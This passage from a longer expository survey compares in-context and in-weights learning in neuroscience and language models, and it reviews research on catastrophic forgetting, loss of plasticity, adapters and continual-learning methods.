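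Recent work challenges the common scientific claim that adult brains can reorganise on a large scale, for example by giving the area for a lost hand over to the face. Makin and Krakauer re-examined ten well-known cases in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) and argued that the changes mostly strengthen existing inputs, without giving the region a new function. In a more direct test, Schone and colleagues (2025) scanned three people before a planned arm amputation and for up to five years afterwards. When the patients tried to move their missing fingers, the hand area responded much as it had before surgery, and the lip area had not spread into it. The sample was small, but most earlier studies compared amputees with other people, so they could not measure how each person's brain had changed.

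Experiments with monkeys suggest why some learning is quick and some is slow. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, placed electrodes in the motor cortex of two monkeys. A computer turned the activity of about 90 recorded signals into the movement of a cursor. The signals did not vary independently, and most of their variation followed about ten shared patterns:

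activity ≈ average + (fixed pattern weights) × (10 changing values)

The researchers then changed how activity moved the cursor. If the monkeys could regain control by using combinations of the ten patterns differently, they usually learned to do so within hours. If they needed activity outside those patterns, they made much less progress in that time. In 2018, Golub and colleagues confirmed that the monkeys learned quickly by reusing their existing range of activity and linking it to different movements. In 2019, Oby and colleagues gave monkeys several days of gradual training on the harder kind of change. The monkeys developed new patterns of activity, which accounted for their improvement.

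This somewhat resembles the difference between in-context and in-weights learning. A frozen model can put its existing abilities to new uses within a session, but Byrnes doubts that it can acquire a new way of thinking without changing its weights. The monkey results show that a brain can face a similar limit and get past it with days of practice. They don't show that the same division applies to learning accountancy or mathematics, or that quick learning leaves synapses unchanged, although people can adapt to some tasks without lasting synaptic change.

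### Henry Molaison

The nearest human case of lost consolidation is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. His intelligence was unaffected, he could hold a conversation, and he still remembered his early life. But he lost his memories of much of the period before the operation, and he could no longer form new memories of events. He did not recognise researchers who had worked with him for years.

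He could keep information in mind as long as he attended to it. The psychologist Brenda Milner once asked him to remember the number 584, and he did so for 15 minutes by repeating an elaborate scheme for working it out. Soon after she distracted him, he forgot both the number and the request. In later tests he failed to learn the meanings of a few unfamiliar words, despite a great deal of practice.

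He could still learn some skills. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which is awkward at first for everyone. Over three days he became quick and accurate, although each day he had no memory of doing it before. McClelland and colleagues list other skills that people with this kind of amnesia learn normally, such as reading mirror-reversed print or judging whether new items follow the same hidden rules as a set they have seen. In their theory, these abilities come from small changes in the neocortex and other regions that add up over many repetitions.

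Repetition can also teach facts, though slowly. Molaison eventually drew an accurate floor plan of a house he had moved into after his surgery. In the 1980s Elizabeth Glisky and colleagues taught people with severe amnesia computing vocabulary and simple ways to operate a computer. The patients needed far more practice than other people, and what they learned was often tied to the situation and wording in which they learned it. An amnesic bookkeeper might therefore learn to enter invoices in a new program but have trouble when the firm changed the form.

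Like a frozen model, Molaison kept what he had learned before a certain date, could reason about what was in front of him, and forgot it when his attention moved on. But he could hold only a few digits or a short conversation in mind, whereas a model can hold the text of several novels and reread its notes the next morning. His brain also kept changing for 55 years after the operation, which is how he learned to trace the star over three days. A frozen model without notes would not improve from one day to the next.

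In terms of McClelland and colleagues' theory, he had lost his fast store but still had a working slow learner, while a frozen model with good notes has only the fast store. People with semantic dementia are somewhat closer to the frozen model. The disease damages the part of the neocortex that holds the meanings of words, while the hippocampus often works fairly well in the early years. These patients tend to remember last month better than their youth. They can relearn lost words through daily practice, but the words tend to fade once they stop. Even this match is poor, because the disease also destroys old knowledge, which a frozen model keeps in full.

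## Whether learning in context generalizes as learning in weights does

Byrnes expects in-context learning to fall well short of producing new understanding, while Amodei compares it to a slightly weaker form of learning on the job. Since 2022, researchers have explained part of how in-context learning works. Several groups have taught models the same material in context and through weight updates, and some have tested people too. In small, controlled tests, models have usually generalized better from context than from weight updates. But the tests were short, and the models were mostly old or very small.

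### How attention uses earlier text

Attention is the operation by which a transformer connects one piece of text to another. The network represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. In an attention layer, it computes three further vectors from each token. The key describes what the token contains, the query describes what would be useful at this position, and the value holds the information to pass on. In simplified form, the update for token j is

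new vector j = old vector j + Σ shareᵢⱼ × valueᵢ

shareᵢⱼ = softmax(keyᵢ · queryⱼ)

where the sum runs over the tokens up to j. The product keyᵢ · queryⱼ is large when the two vectors point the same way, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Most of the new information at each position therefore comes from the tokens that best match its query. The matrices that produce keys, queries and values are part of the frozen weights, but the shares depend on the text. This is why a frozen network can respond differently once a manual is in its context.

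Two attention layers are enough for a simple kind of in-context learning. Suppose a context contains "invoice 4471 Hartley" and later ends with "invoice 4471". An early layer adds information about the preceding token, "4471", to the vector for "Hartley". In a later layer, the query from the final "4471" matches that information, and the network copies "Hartley" as its prediction. Olsson and colleagues described this circuit, the induction head, in 2022 and suggested that it accounts for much of in-context learning.

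### One layer of attention as one step of training

Copying can't explain how a model answers a question whose answer is nowhere in its context. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that in one restricted setting attention can also do the work of training. Each context holds N worked examples, which pair an input xᵢ with an answer yᵢ, followed by a new input with no answer. The answers follow a rule y = W x, and the numbers in W differ from one context to the next. The usual way to find W is gradient descent, which measures the error

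L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

and then moves W a step in the direction that reduces the error fastest:

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

Here η sets the size of the step. If W starts at zero, the prediction for the new input after one step is

ΔW x_new = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_new)

This is attention without the softmax, with the example inputs as keys, the new input as the query and the answers as values. The layer never stores W, but its output is the same as an updated W would give.

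Suppose the worked examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new input is 3. Attention multiplies each example input by the new one, which gives 3 and 6, and then by the example's answer, which gives 6 and 24. These add up to 30. If η is 0.4, the factor η/N is 0.2 and the prediction is 6. Gradient descent would move W from 0 to 2, which gives the same prediction, 2 × 3 = 6.

To check whether training finds this solution, the researchers also trained small networks on a stream of new tasks, each with ten examples. Once corrected for scale, the weights of a one-layer network closely matched those they had worked out by hand. The network also did as badly as gradient descent on inputs outside the range it had trained on. Networks with more layers did better than the same number of plain gradient descent steps, and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs. *Transformers Learn to Achieve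 Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers instead learn a second-order method, which accounts for how the slope of the error changes and needs fewer steps. On either account, a frozen network can run a learning algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues call such networks mesa-optimizers, a term for optimizers that arise inside something another optimizer has produced. Yudkowsky and Soares see the same relation between human brains and evolution.

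In one respect the result supports Byrnes's doubts. Each layer performs roughly one step, so one pass through the network allows only a few. When the researchers added the other standard parts of a transformer, the network could also fit curves, but it did so by learning

y = W m(x)

where m(x) is a set of features that the frozen weights compute. The context determines W but can't change m. A model without the features that a new subject needs would have to build them from the ones it has, perhaps by writing out intermediate results. Still, a large model has a vast stock of features, and this evidence comes from small networks on simple problems. The match was also worse with the softmax, which LLMs normally use. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their account to explain only part of in-context learning.

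### The same facts in context and in weights

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small new dataset. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning with in-context learning in Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They used invented facts, which the model could not have learned in pretraining, and scored which of a fixed set of answers it preferred.

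A dataset by Berglund and colleagues describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Models fine-tuned on it learn to go from the name to the description, but often can't go from the description to the name, a failure known as the reversal curse. When Lampinen and colleagues tested this, the fine-tuned model got almost none of the reversed questions right. It did worse than guessing because it always preferred names it had seen as answers during training. With the whole dataset in its context, the model got nearly all of them right.

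A richer dataset described 110 kinds of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, with made-up words replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives. For example, "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded" became "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony", from which the model should conclude that gruds are rony. The researchers put only about an eighth of the articles in the model's context, because longer contexts caused interference, but the model still reversed and combined facts better than it did after fine-tuning. Context gave little advantage for categories about which the model had learned only one fact.

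Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals in this dataset, though it had not with the celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts in the articles supported the reversed conclusions. If so, weight updates generalize better when new facts belong to a connected body of knowledge, as most facts about a job do.

In a preliminary experiment, the model learned an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. With only a few examples, it usually did better learning in context than through fine-tuning. Adding examples made little difference to in-context learning but kept improving the results of fine-tuning.

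The advantage of context also depended on the model and the wording. A smaller version of Gemini did worse in context than after fine-tuning on some tests, and replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense reduced in-context scores. The researchers tested only Gemini models. They often got the best results by having the model write out inferences from the facts and then fine-tuning it on those too.

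A likely explanation is that fine-tuning makes the training sentences more probable without requiring the model to work out what they imply. When the sentences are in its context, the model can apply reasoning skills it learned in pretraining. Those skills are in the weights, so the experiment compares two ways of adding facts to a model that already knows how to reason. It provides much less evidence about how a model could acquire a new way of reasoning.

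### People and models learn a ranking

McClelland, who helped develop the theory of fast and slow memory stores, took part in the Gemini study and also in a comparison of language models with people, *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*. At Stanford, he and Han recruited 72 Americans online to learn a made-up ranking of five famous people by chess skill. The participants judged statements such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Presley" and then saw the correct answer. The statements compared only neighbours in the ranking and always named each pair in the same order. After 20 rounds of eight statements, the participants judged every possible pair in both orders, without feedback.

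Three openly available models, DeepSeek 67B and two versions of Llama 70B, learned the same statements through fine-tuning or in context. In context, they passed 90% accuracy within two rounds. People took ten rounds on average, and fine-tuned models took 35.

People did best on the final test, scoring 90% when the ranking placed Einstein above Elvis Presley, as most people would expect, and 86% when it placed Presley higher. Fine-tuned models scored 79% and 73%. They remembered every statement they had been trained on, but did no better than chance when the names came in the opposite order. Models did better in context than after fine-tuning, but not as well as people, and they were more easily misled when Presley ranked above Einstein.

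The researchers excluded 18 people who had not learned the practice statements well enough, so the human scores come only from successful learners. All the model runs met the same standard. Keeping the full ranking in mind may have helped the remaining 54 people do well. Of these, 37 said they had done so during the test, and people who used a ranking scored about 10 percentage points higher and answered faster than those who did not. When the researchers gave one of the Llama models the ranking as a single line, it scored almost perfectly.

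These models could use a good summary but did not reliably write one themselves, even when allowed to reason before answering. For a model that depends on notes, the ability to summarize matters more than memory. One line with the ranking was much more useful than a complete file of the practice statements would have been. Newer models, with more training in reasoning, may be better at noticing what to summarize. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes rewarding models for notes that help later copies, which would train the same ability.

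### Learning a rule or remembering the answers

Learners can also differ in whether they learn a rule at all. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, studied this in 530 people and in small transformers trained from scratch. Each person saw a picture surrounded by a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, and had to choose a digit. During practice, the ring always contained a copy of the central picture, and the right digit was three steps clockwise from that copy. Nobody told the participants the rule. They could discover it or memorize which digit went with each picture.

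The researchers varied how often pictures came up again. The chance of seeing the k-th most common picture was proportional to

1 / k^α

When α was 0, every picture in the 150 practice trials was new, while at α = 4 one picture appeared 139 times. Two tests then measured what people had learned. One used new pictures, so people could find the answer only by using the rule. The other used familiar pictures with no copy in the ring, so they could find it only from memory. Guessing would give about 10% correct on either test.

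| Practice | Learner | New pictures, answer from the rule | Familiar pictures, answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every picture new (α = 0) | People | 86% | 7% |
| | Transformers | Nearly 100% | About chance |
| Mostly one picture (α = 4) | People | 17% | 97% |
| | Transformers | About chance | Nearly 100% |

People and transformers both switched from the rule to memory at around α = 1, and very few used both. When half the practice was varied and half repetitive, 17 of 50 people and about 31 of 50 transformers learned both. A repeat of the first experiment with 120 new people gave the same main results.

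The order of practice affected people and transformers differently. Two groups of 50 people had the same mix of varied and repetitive practice in opposite orders. The group that began with varied pictures did better with new pictures than the other group and remembered familiar ones equally well. Transformers learned whichever strategy suited the first half of their training and lost it during the second. The human result supports teaching varied examples first, though the evidence for a difference was weak when the researchers combined both tests into one score.

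The paper calls remembering the pairs "in-weights learning" and using the ring "in-context learning". These names fit the transformers better than the people, because a person who learned a pairing a few minutes earlier probably relied on fast memory rather than slow change in the neocortex. Both people and transformers had to learn during practice that the ring was worth using. Practice changed whether they stored answers or a way of finding them.

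In these small networks, repetitive practice made the model answer from memory even when the context pointed to a different answer. If a deployed model kept training on a firm's mostly routine work, it might likewise make less use of new information in context. The effect may not be as strong in a large pretrained model, and the researchers caution that scale could change the result.

### A fast learner and a slow learner in one network

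A violinist may need 10,000 hours to master the instrument, but can pick up a mandolin and quickly work out how its strings are tuned. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) use this example in *The Dynamic Interplay Between In-Context and In-Weight Learning* to illustrate a common distinction in psychology. People can work out a rule from a few examples held in working memory, and they can also improve slowly by trial and error. Many psychologists have explained this with two separate learning systems. Russin and colleagues propose that one neural network can do both, learning quickly in context and slowly through weight changes.

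They based this partly on how the order of practice affects people's learning. In an earlier experiment, people sorted simple figures into two categories. When a short rule separated the categories, such as "short lines belong to A", people learned better if they saw all the examples of one category before the other. When the category depended on combining two features in a way that was hard to put into words, they learned better if the examples were mixed.

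The researchers first trained a network on many related sorting tasks, so that it could learn new ones in context. They then gave it an unfamiliar task and let its weights change as well. The network reproduced both effects. When the task had a short rule and the examples were grouped, it solved the task in context almost immediately. When the task had no short rule, it made many errors, which caused large changes in its weights. If the examples were grouped, learning the second category then damaged what it had learned about the first.

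The researchers chose the earlier training tasks so that in-context learning would favour rules and grouped examples, which makes those effects less surprising. Their test of ordinary LLMs is better evidence. In a previous study, people learned where coloured animals belonged on a grid, with colour setting one coordinate and animal the other. They saw 9 of the 25 combinations and had to work out the rest. Of those who saw the examples in groups, 47 of 58 succeeded, compared with 36 of 60 who saw them mixed. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, learning only in context, also did well and did better with grouped examples. When the researchers rotated the grid so that no simple rule applied, both models did poorly.

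On a rotated grid, a person or a network whose weights still change could fall back on slow practice, but a deployed LLM can't. This is a specific version of Patel's complaint that practice doesn't help LLMs, for skills that depend on many small cues and are hard to capture in a short written instruction.

The account also predicts that a network that learns a task quickly in context will store little in its weights, because weights change in response to errors and the network makes few. To test this, Russin and colleagues randomly blocked the network's attention to some of the examples. It then learned more slowly and made more errors, but it remembered more when they later removed the context completely. Similarly, in earlier experiments, people who had to keep more items in mind learned more slowly but retained more of what they had learned.

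A developer who let a model learn from its work would face the same problem. The model would solve many tasks using its notes, so error-driven training on those tasks would change its weights very little. If the developer wanted the knowledge in the weights, the model would have to practise without the notes.

### Several tasks in one context

At work, a model's context fills up with a mixture of tasks, and earlier ones can interfere with later ones. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analysed this with a simplified attention layer like the one in von Oswald and colleagues' work. Each task has its own rule, y = w x, and all the examples stay in a single context. With enough examples, the remaining error on task t is roughly

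‖(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_t) / t − w_t‖²

because the layer averages over every task so far. If one firm's rule is w = 1 and the next firm's is w = 3, the layer will use 2 for the second firm. More examples from both won't correct this. If the rules are similar, the earlier examples help.

A real transformer can attend more selectively. To see whether the problem persists, the researchers tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Chinese LLM, with its weights frozen. The prompt contained examples of judging whether a text was positive or negative, followed by examples of sorting news into four topics. The table gives the model's accuracy on each task alone and with both in the context.

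| Examples per task | Sentiment alone | Sentiment, after the news task | News alone | News, after the sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.4% | 47.2% | 73.6% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 46.8% | 70.2% | 63.0% |
| 5 | 94.8% | 49.6% | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| 19 | 92.2% | 53.6% | 66.8% | 68.4% |

With 19 examples, accuracy on the news task had recovered, but accuracy on sentiment stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. The sentiment examples were still in the context, so no information had been lost. Li and colleagues conclude that the forgetting comes from how attention combines the material. The prompt may also have left it unclear which task the last question belonged to, and a clear instruction might have prevented many of the errors. Results from a model this small are a poor guide to how the best models of 2026 would do.

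Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*. They gave models several tasks in a row, built from artificial symbol sequences, and varied the spacing between practice examples. People usually remember more when they spread practice out, up to a point, and some LLMs showed the same pattern. Models with a form of attention that needs less compute, such as Mamba and RWKV, forgot more like people do but remembered less than transformers. So the arrangement of a context can improve retention, and a system that manages a model's notes could repeat important ones at intervals.

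### A language from one grammar book

Byrnes's thought experiment about an unfamiliar textbook has a rough counterpart in translation. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether LLMs could learn Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online, from a grammar book and other reference materials. They scored each translation by how closely its letter sequences matched a reference translation, with 100 as a perfect match. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the materials in its context, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

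Later the same year, Seth Aycock and colleagues found that almost all of the benefit came from the book's example translations rather than its explanations of grammar. Those explanations are the part of the book most like a theory, so the finding supports Byrnes's doubts about the LLMs of that time. Kalamang also has a lot in common with languages in the training data, so it is much less strange than the field of science he imagined.

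### How long the learning lasted

None of these experiments followed a learner for years. The people in the Stanford study took their test after a short break for arithmetic, and those who learned the picture rule had at most 150 practice trials. Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini for no more than 1,000 steps. The researchers also supplied the material, so no learner had to make a discovery, keep it and use it to make the next one. Byrnes thinks that process requires changing weights.

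Over these short periods, learning in context worked better when the relevant facts fitted in the window and the model could reach the answer by reversing them, combining them or applying a short rule. Learning in weights worked better when there was no short rule, or when the learner had to answer without the material in front of it. It also improved more with additional examples. An experienced bookkeeper relies on both, since she can look up the rule on refunds, but her sense that an invoice looks wrong comes from seeing thousands of them and would be hard to write down.

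Tests with longer experience would probably favour weight changes more than these do. Lampinen and colleagues had to shorten a set of articles much smaller than a year of office text to limit interference in Gemini's context. A good system of notes would avoid some of this interference by loading only what a task needs, but the notes would have to capture knowledge that has no short description. Simply fine-tuning a model on each day's work, however, would be subject to the reversal curse.

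## Whether a model's weights can keep changing without losing earlier skills

If a deployed model trained on each day's work, it could build lasting skill through practice, much as a bookkeeper does. But training on new material can wipe out old skills, and a network that trains for a long time on changing tasks can gradually lose its ability to learn. Researchers have methods for limiting both problems, and in 2026 several groups compared them, mostly on small models.

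### Two firms and one shared weight

Suppose that a tiny network predicts how many weeks two firms, Hartley and Moss, take to pay an invoice:

weeks = w + b × z

Here w and b are weights, and z is 0 for Hartley and 1 for Moss. Hartley pays after two weeks and Moss after four. The network's prediction for Hartley depends only on w, while its prediction for Moss depends on both weights. With w = 2 and b = 2, the network predicts both firms' payment times correctly.

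Both weights start at 0. The developer trains first on Hartley's invoices, which raises w to 2 and leaves b alone, and then only on Moss's. The network predicts two weeks for Moss, but Moss pays after four. Both weights affect that prediction equally, so gradient descent raises each by 1, to w = 3 and b = 1. The prediction for Moss is now right, but the one for Hartley has risen to three weeks, although Hartley still pays after two.

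Catastrophic forgetting is the same effect in a network with a great many weights, most of which contribute to many skills. The network in the example had enough capacity to learn both firms, and it failed only because of the order of training.

The oldest remedy is replay, mixing old examples with new ones. If the developer trains on Hartley's invoices again, w returns to 2. Training on Moss's again then gives w = 2.5 and b = 1.5, and repeating both steps gives 2.25 and 1.75. With more repetition, both weights approach 2. Replay resembles what McClelland and colleagues think the hippocampus does for the neocortex. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the blog Infinite Faculty, replay has usually required storing the original examples, which becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows.

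Another remedy is to penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old skills. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a well-known version in 2017:

loss = error on the new task + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, F is zero for b, because b has no effect on the prediction for Hartley. Training with the penalty would therefore end with w at 2 and put the whole change into b. But each new task gives the penalty more weights to protect, which leaves fewer free for the next task.

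### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose its ability to learn without any such penalty, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). In one experiment, a network had to learn 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. Its accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, roughly that of a simple linear model. The later tasks were no harder, so the network itself must have become worse at learning.

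A network trained on a long sequence of tasks can lose its ability to learn, partly because some units come to output zero for every input and training no longer corrects them. Weights can also grow so large that ordinary updates have little effect. Dohare and colleagues kept resetting a very small fraction of the least useful units to random values, and the network went on learning throughout the sequence.

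The Infinite Faculty essay argues that loss of plasticity is a less general problem than this suggests. Standard techniques reduce it, such as weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Some researchers also argue that abrupt switches between tasks exaggerate it, and that a gradually changing environment would do less harm. However, a language model with eight billion weights did lose plasticity in a 2026 experiment.

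### Small changes to a large model

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix W of weights, the model uses

W′ = W + α B A

where B and A are long, thin matrices and α scales their effect. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 contains only 131,072, less than 1% as many. In the example of the two firms, w would stay frozen and b would be the adapter. Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can improve the recipes but would be a clumsy way to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

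Sparse updates change only a few of the weights. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) used a model with a large table of memory slots and updated only the slots that new text used much more than ordinary text did. After the model had learned new facts, its score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% after LoRA and 89% after ordinary fine-tuning.

In November 2026, MIT researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly edit a small model's weights, The Rio Times reports. Astra changed 0.016% of them, and the model's score on a 500-problem maths test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. In a paper from the same month, a model that edited its own weights gained at most 6.6 percentage points. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

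Test-time training updates some weights while the model is in use. In Google's Titans design, a small memory network runs beside a frozen core and changes its own weights in response to surprising input. Google's later Hope design has several blocks of weights that change at different speeds, so new information can start in the fast blocks and gradually influence the slow ones. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post from early 2026, describes a test in which Google's researchers built these blocks into a version of Llama 3 and gave it two little-used languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, in one context. A standard model largely lost the first language after it was given the second. The modified model, with three speeds of learning, recovered nearly all of that loss.

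Generated adapters avoid most of the training. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, describe a network H that reads a document c and outputs an adapter for a frozen language model, usually in less than a second. They trained H to minimise

KL( p(answer | question, c; θ) ‖ p(answer | question; θ + H(c)) )

KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The left-hand distribution comes from the model with the document in its context, and the right-hand one comes from the same model with the adapter but without the document. H therefore learns to put into the weights what the model would have got from reading the document.

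In one test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in a long text. The language model had a window of about 8,000 tokens, but with the generated adapter it found the number with almost perfect accuracy in texts of up to 40,000 tokens. On ordinary reading-comprehension questions, it scored 82.5% as high with the adapter alone as it did with the passage. Answering without the passage saves a lot of computing, but the 17.5% shortfall could matter in a bookkeeper's work.

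By the autumn, researchers had extended the idea to much larger models. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a network that writes adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. With nothing in its context, the adapted model predicted the next token of an unseen document correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than without the adapter. The documents were no longer than 4,096 tokens, and the researchers had not yet tested the adapters on real tasks. *vSFT* (2026) uses generated adapters to update an agent repeatedly from a supervisor's written comments, which are similar to the feedback Patel wanted to give his podcast tools.

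These adapters show that a model can store a document's contents without rereading it. Byrnes's doubts are about a harder task, working through a new subject and developing better ideas than the document contained.

### Twenty facts, one at a time

Most of these methods get a single update right more easily than a long series. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, 20 invented facts in sequence, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. They trained a LoRA adapter on each fact and merged it into the weights before starting on the next. The tests required the model to do more than repeat the facts, for example to say whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

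One version of the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and answers, and consequences of the fact. After training on all 20 facts, the model trained on repetition correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. With a different set of facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

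The researchers then tested whether retention depends on how a model learns the original fact or on how it learns the facts that follow. They taught one fact, added ten more, and asked about the first:

| Training on the original fact | Ten later facts by repetition | Ten later facts by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Only the way the model was trained on later facts made a clear difference to whether it kept earlier ones. Teaching a fact with varied examples did not protect it when later facts were taught by repeating a sentence. One explanation is that repetition changes the weights more than varied examples do, and the researchers did not control for the size of the updates.

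Penalising each new adapter for overlapping with earlier ones cut the overlap by more than half, but the score on questions that required using the facts rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%.

Much of the forgetting was a failure to retrieve facts rather than a loss of them. When the model trained by repetition could no longer answer any question about a fact, it still gave the original sentence a higher probability than before it learned the fact, typically keeping about 69% of the increase. Most of its wrong answers used content from a fact it had learned later. But training also affected more than the 20 facts. After training on varied examples, the model's score on 100 unrelated questions, mostly on maths and general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

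Qwen lost general ability after learning far fewer facts than an office worker hears in a morning. A bookkeeper would not become worse at arithmetic after learning 20 unusual facts about her suppliers. Most of the invented facts contradicted what Qwen had already learned, which probably made them harder to absorb, and large models may lose less ability from such updates.

### Different kinds of change

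Forgetting an old fact is sometimes correct, such as when a firm has changed its payment terms. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and elsewhere, compares eight methods on several kinds of change, using the same model, Qwen3-8B, for each. Some methods rewrote the model's instructions and left its weights frozen, while others trained the weights or compressed text into small additions.

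Self-distillation methods train a model on new material while keeping its answers close to those of an earlier version of itself. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model's own correct attempts. The table gives the main results.

| What changed | A method that did well | A method that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The subject, from using software tools to finance to biology | Self-distillation finished at or above its starting score on all three | Rewriting instructions raised the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
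| Particular facts, in monthly copies of Wikipedia | Reinforcement learning improved on the changed facts by up to 6.2 points and kept the others | Self-distillation cut the score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| Company reports from 2015 to 2020, used to predict share prices | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years, against 50% for guessing | Reinforcement learning and rewritten instructions got worse on later years |

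No method was best in every case. Keeping a model close to its earlier state helped when what it had learned still held, and hurt when facts had changed. Reinforcement learning could handle changed facts but needed reliable rewards, which share prices do not provide. Every method scored low on Wikipedia. The best score on changed facts was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it came from writing the facts into the instructions, which damaged answers about unchanged facts.

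The researchers also tested sequences of tasks in a copy of Gmail, where each step depended on the one before. For example, an agent had to create a label, rename it and then apply it to an email. A written playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-weight model on three-step sequences from 32.4% to 46.5%. An 8-billion-weight model failed every sequence longer than one step until the researchers trained it on a stronger agent's successful attempts. It then completed 40.0% of the three-step sequences, but only 6.7% of the ten-step ones.

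Changing the weights had a larger advantage in a test in *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3-8B had to follow a set of complicated rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them, and the attacker adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. Qwen3-8B met 100 scenarios once each, and a separate process trained an adapter on its recent attempts. Qwen3-8B ended with a success rate of 75.2%, against 27.2% without any learning and 24.1% with past examples in the context.

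This system relied on replay. With one training method, reusing each attempt for up to 25 updates improved results, but reusing it for up to 50 made training collapse because the model had changed too much since the attempt. Fallah and colleagues did not compare the system with the carefully edited notes that *Prosaic Continual Learning* recommends, so the result mainly shows that a collection of past examples is a poor substitute for practice.

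Some updates teach a model connected knowledge rather than isolated facts. Researchers at Georgia Tech invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, including elections and natural disasters, according to Inc. Russia. Their method, Synapse, uses one language model to write news articles, questions, and good and bad answers about these events, and trains another model on them. After this training, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79.07% of questions correctly, compared with 53.73% for one of the best alternatives. The updated models were sometimes worse at recalling exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and an ordinary database search worked better for those.

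### Training weights and instructions together

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alternates between improving a model's written instructions and training its weights. A second language model reads the failed attempts and proposes better instructions. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights a few times while the model uses those instructions. Advice that applies to one task can go in the instructions, so the weights do not have to store it.

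To test plasticity, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on maths and then on a search task, finding the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. After ordinary reinforcement learning on maths, the model's accuracy on the search task fell to about zero within 40 training steps and never recovered. After the combined method, it learned the search task nearly as well as a model with no maths training. When the first task was physics instead, the gap was smaller, 24.2% against 19.9%.

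The model then learned three tasks in a single run of 600 steps, starting with the search task, then predicting the output of a computer program, and finally physics. The figures show its accuracy on the program task at the end of the run.

| Method | Accuracy on the program task |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 20.4% |
| With replay of earlier tasks | 19.1% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 20.2% |
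| With instructions improved once at the start of each task | 34.2% |
| Instructions and weights improved throughout | 40.6% |

All five versions kept their accuracy on the first task, at 44% to 46%. The weaker versions failed because they could not learn the second task, so remedies for forgetting did not help. In other tests, however, plain reinforcement learning did better. It learned six simpler tasks in a row, and it beat the combined method on the search task when that task came last.

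On the search task, the trained weights alone scored 11.6% and the improved instructions alone scored 10.6%, but together they scored 21.2%, so part of the skill stayed outside the weights. On the program task, weights from the combined method scored 43.1% with their instructions. Without them, they scored 25.1%, which is lower than the 38.1% scored by weights from reinforcement learning alone.

Tiwari and colleagues tried to move the instructions' benefit into the weights by distillation, training the model to answer as it would have with the instructions present. Distillation might let a frozen model's discoveries accumulate. In this case, the model's performance improved but levelled off well below that of the combined method.

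### Whether forgetting is the main obstacle

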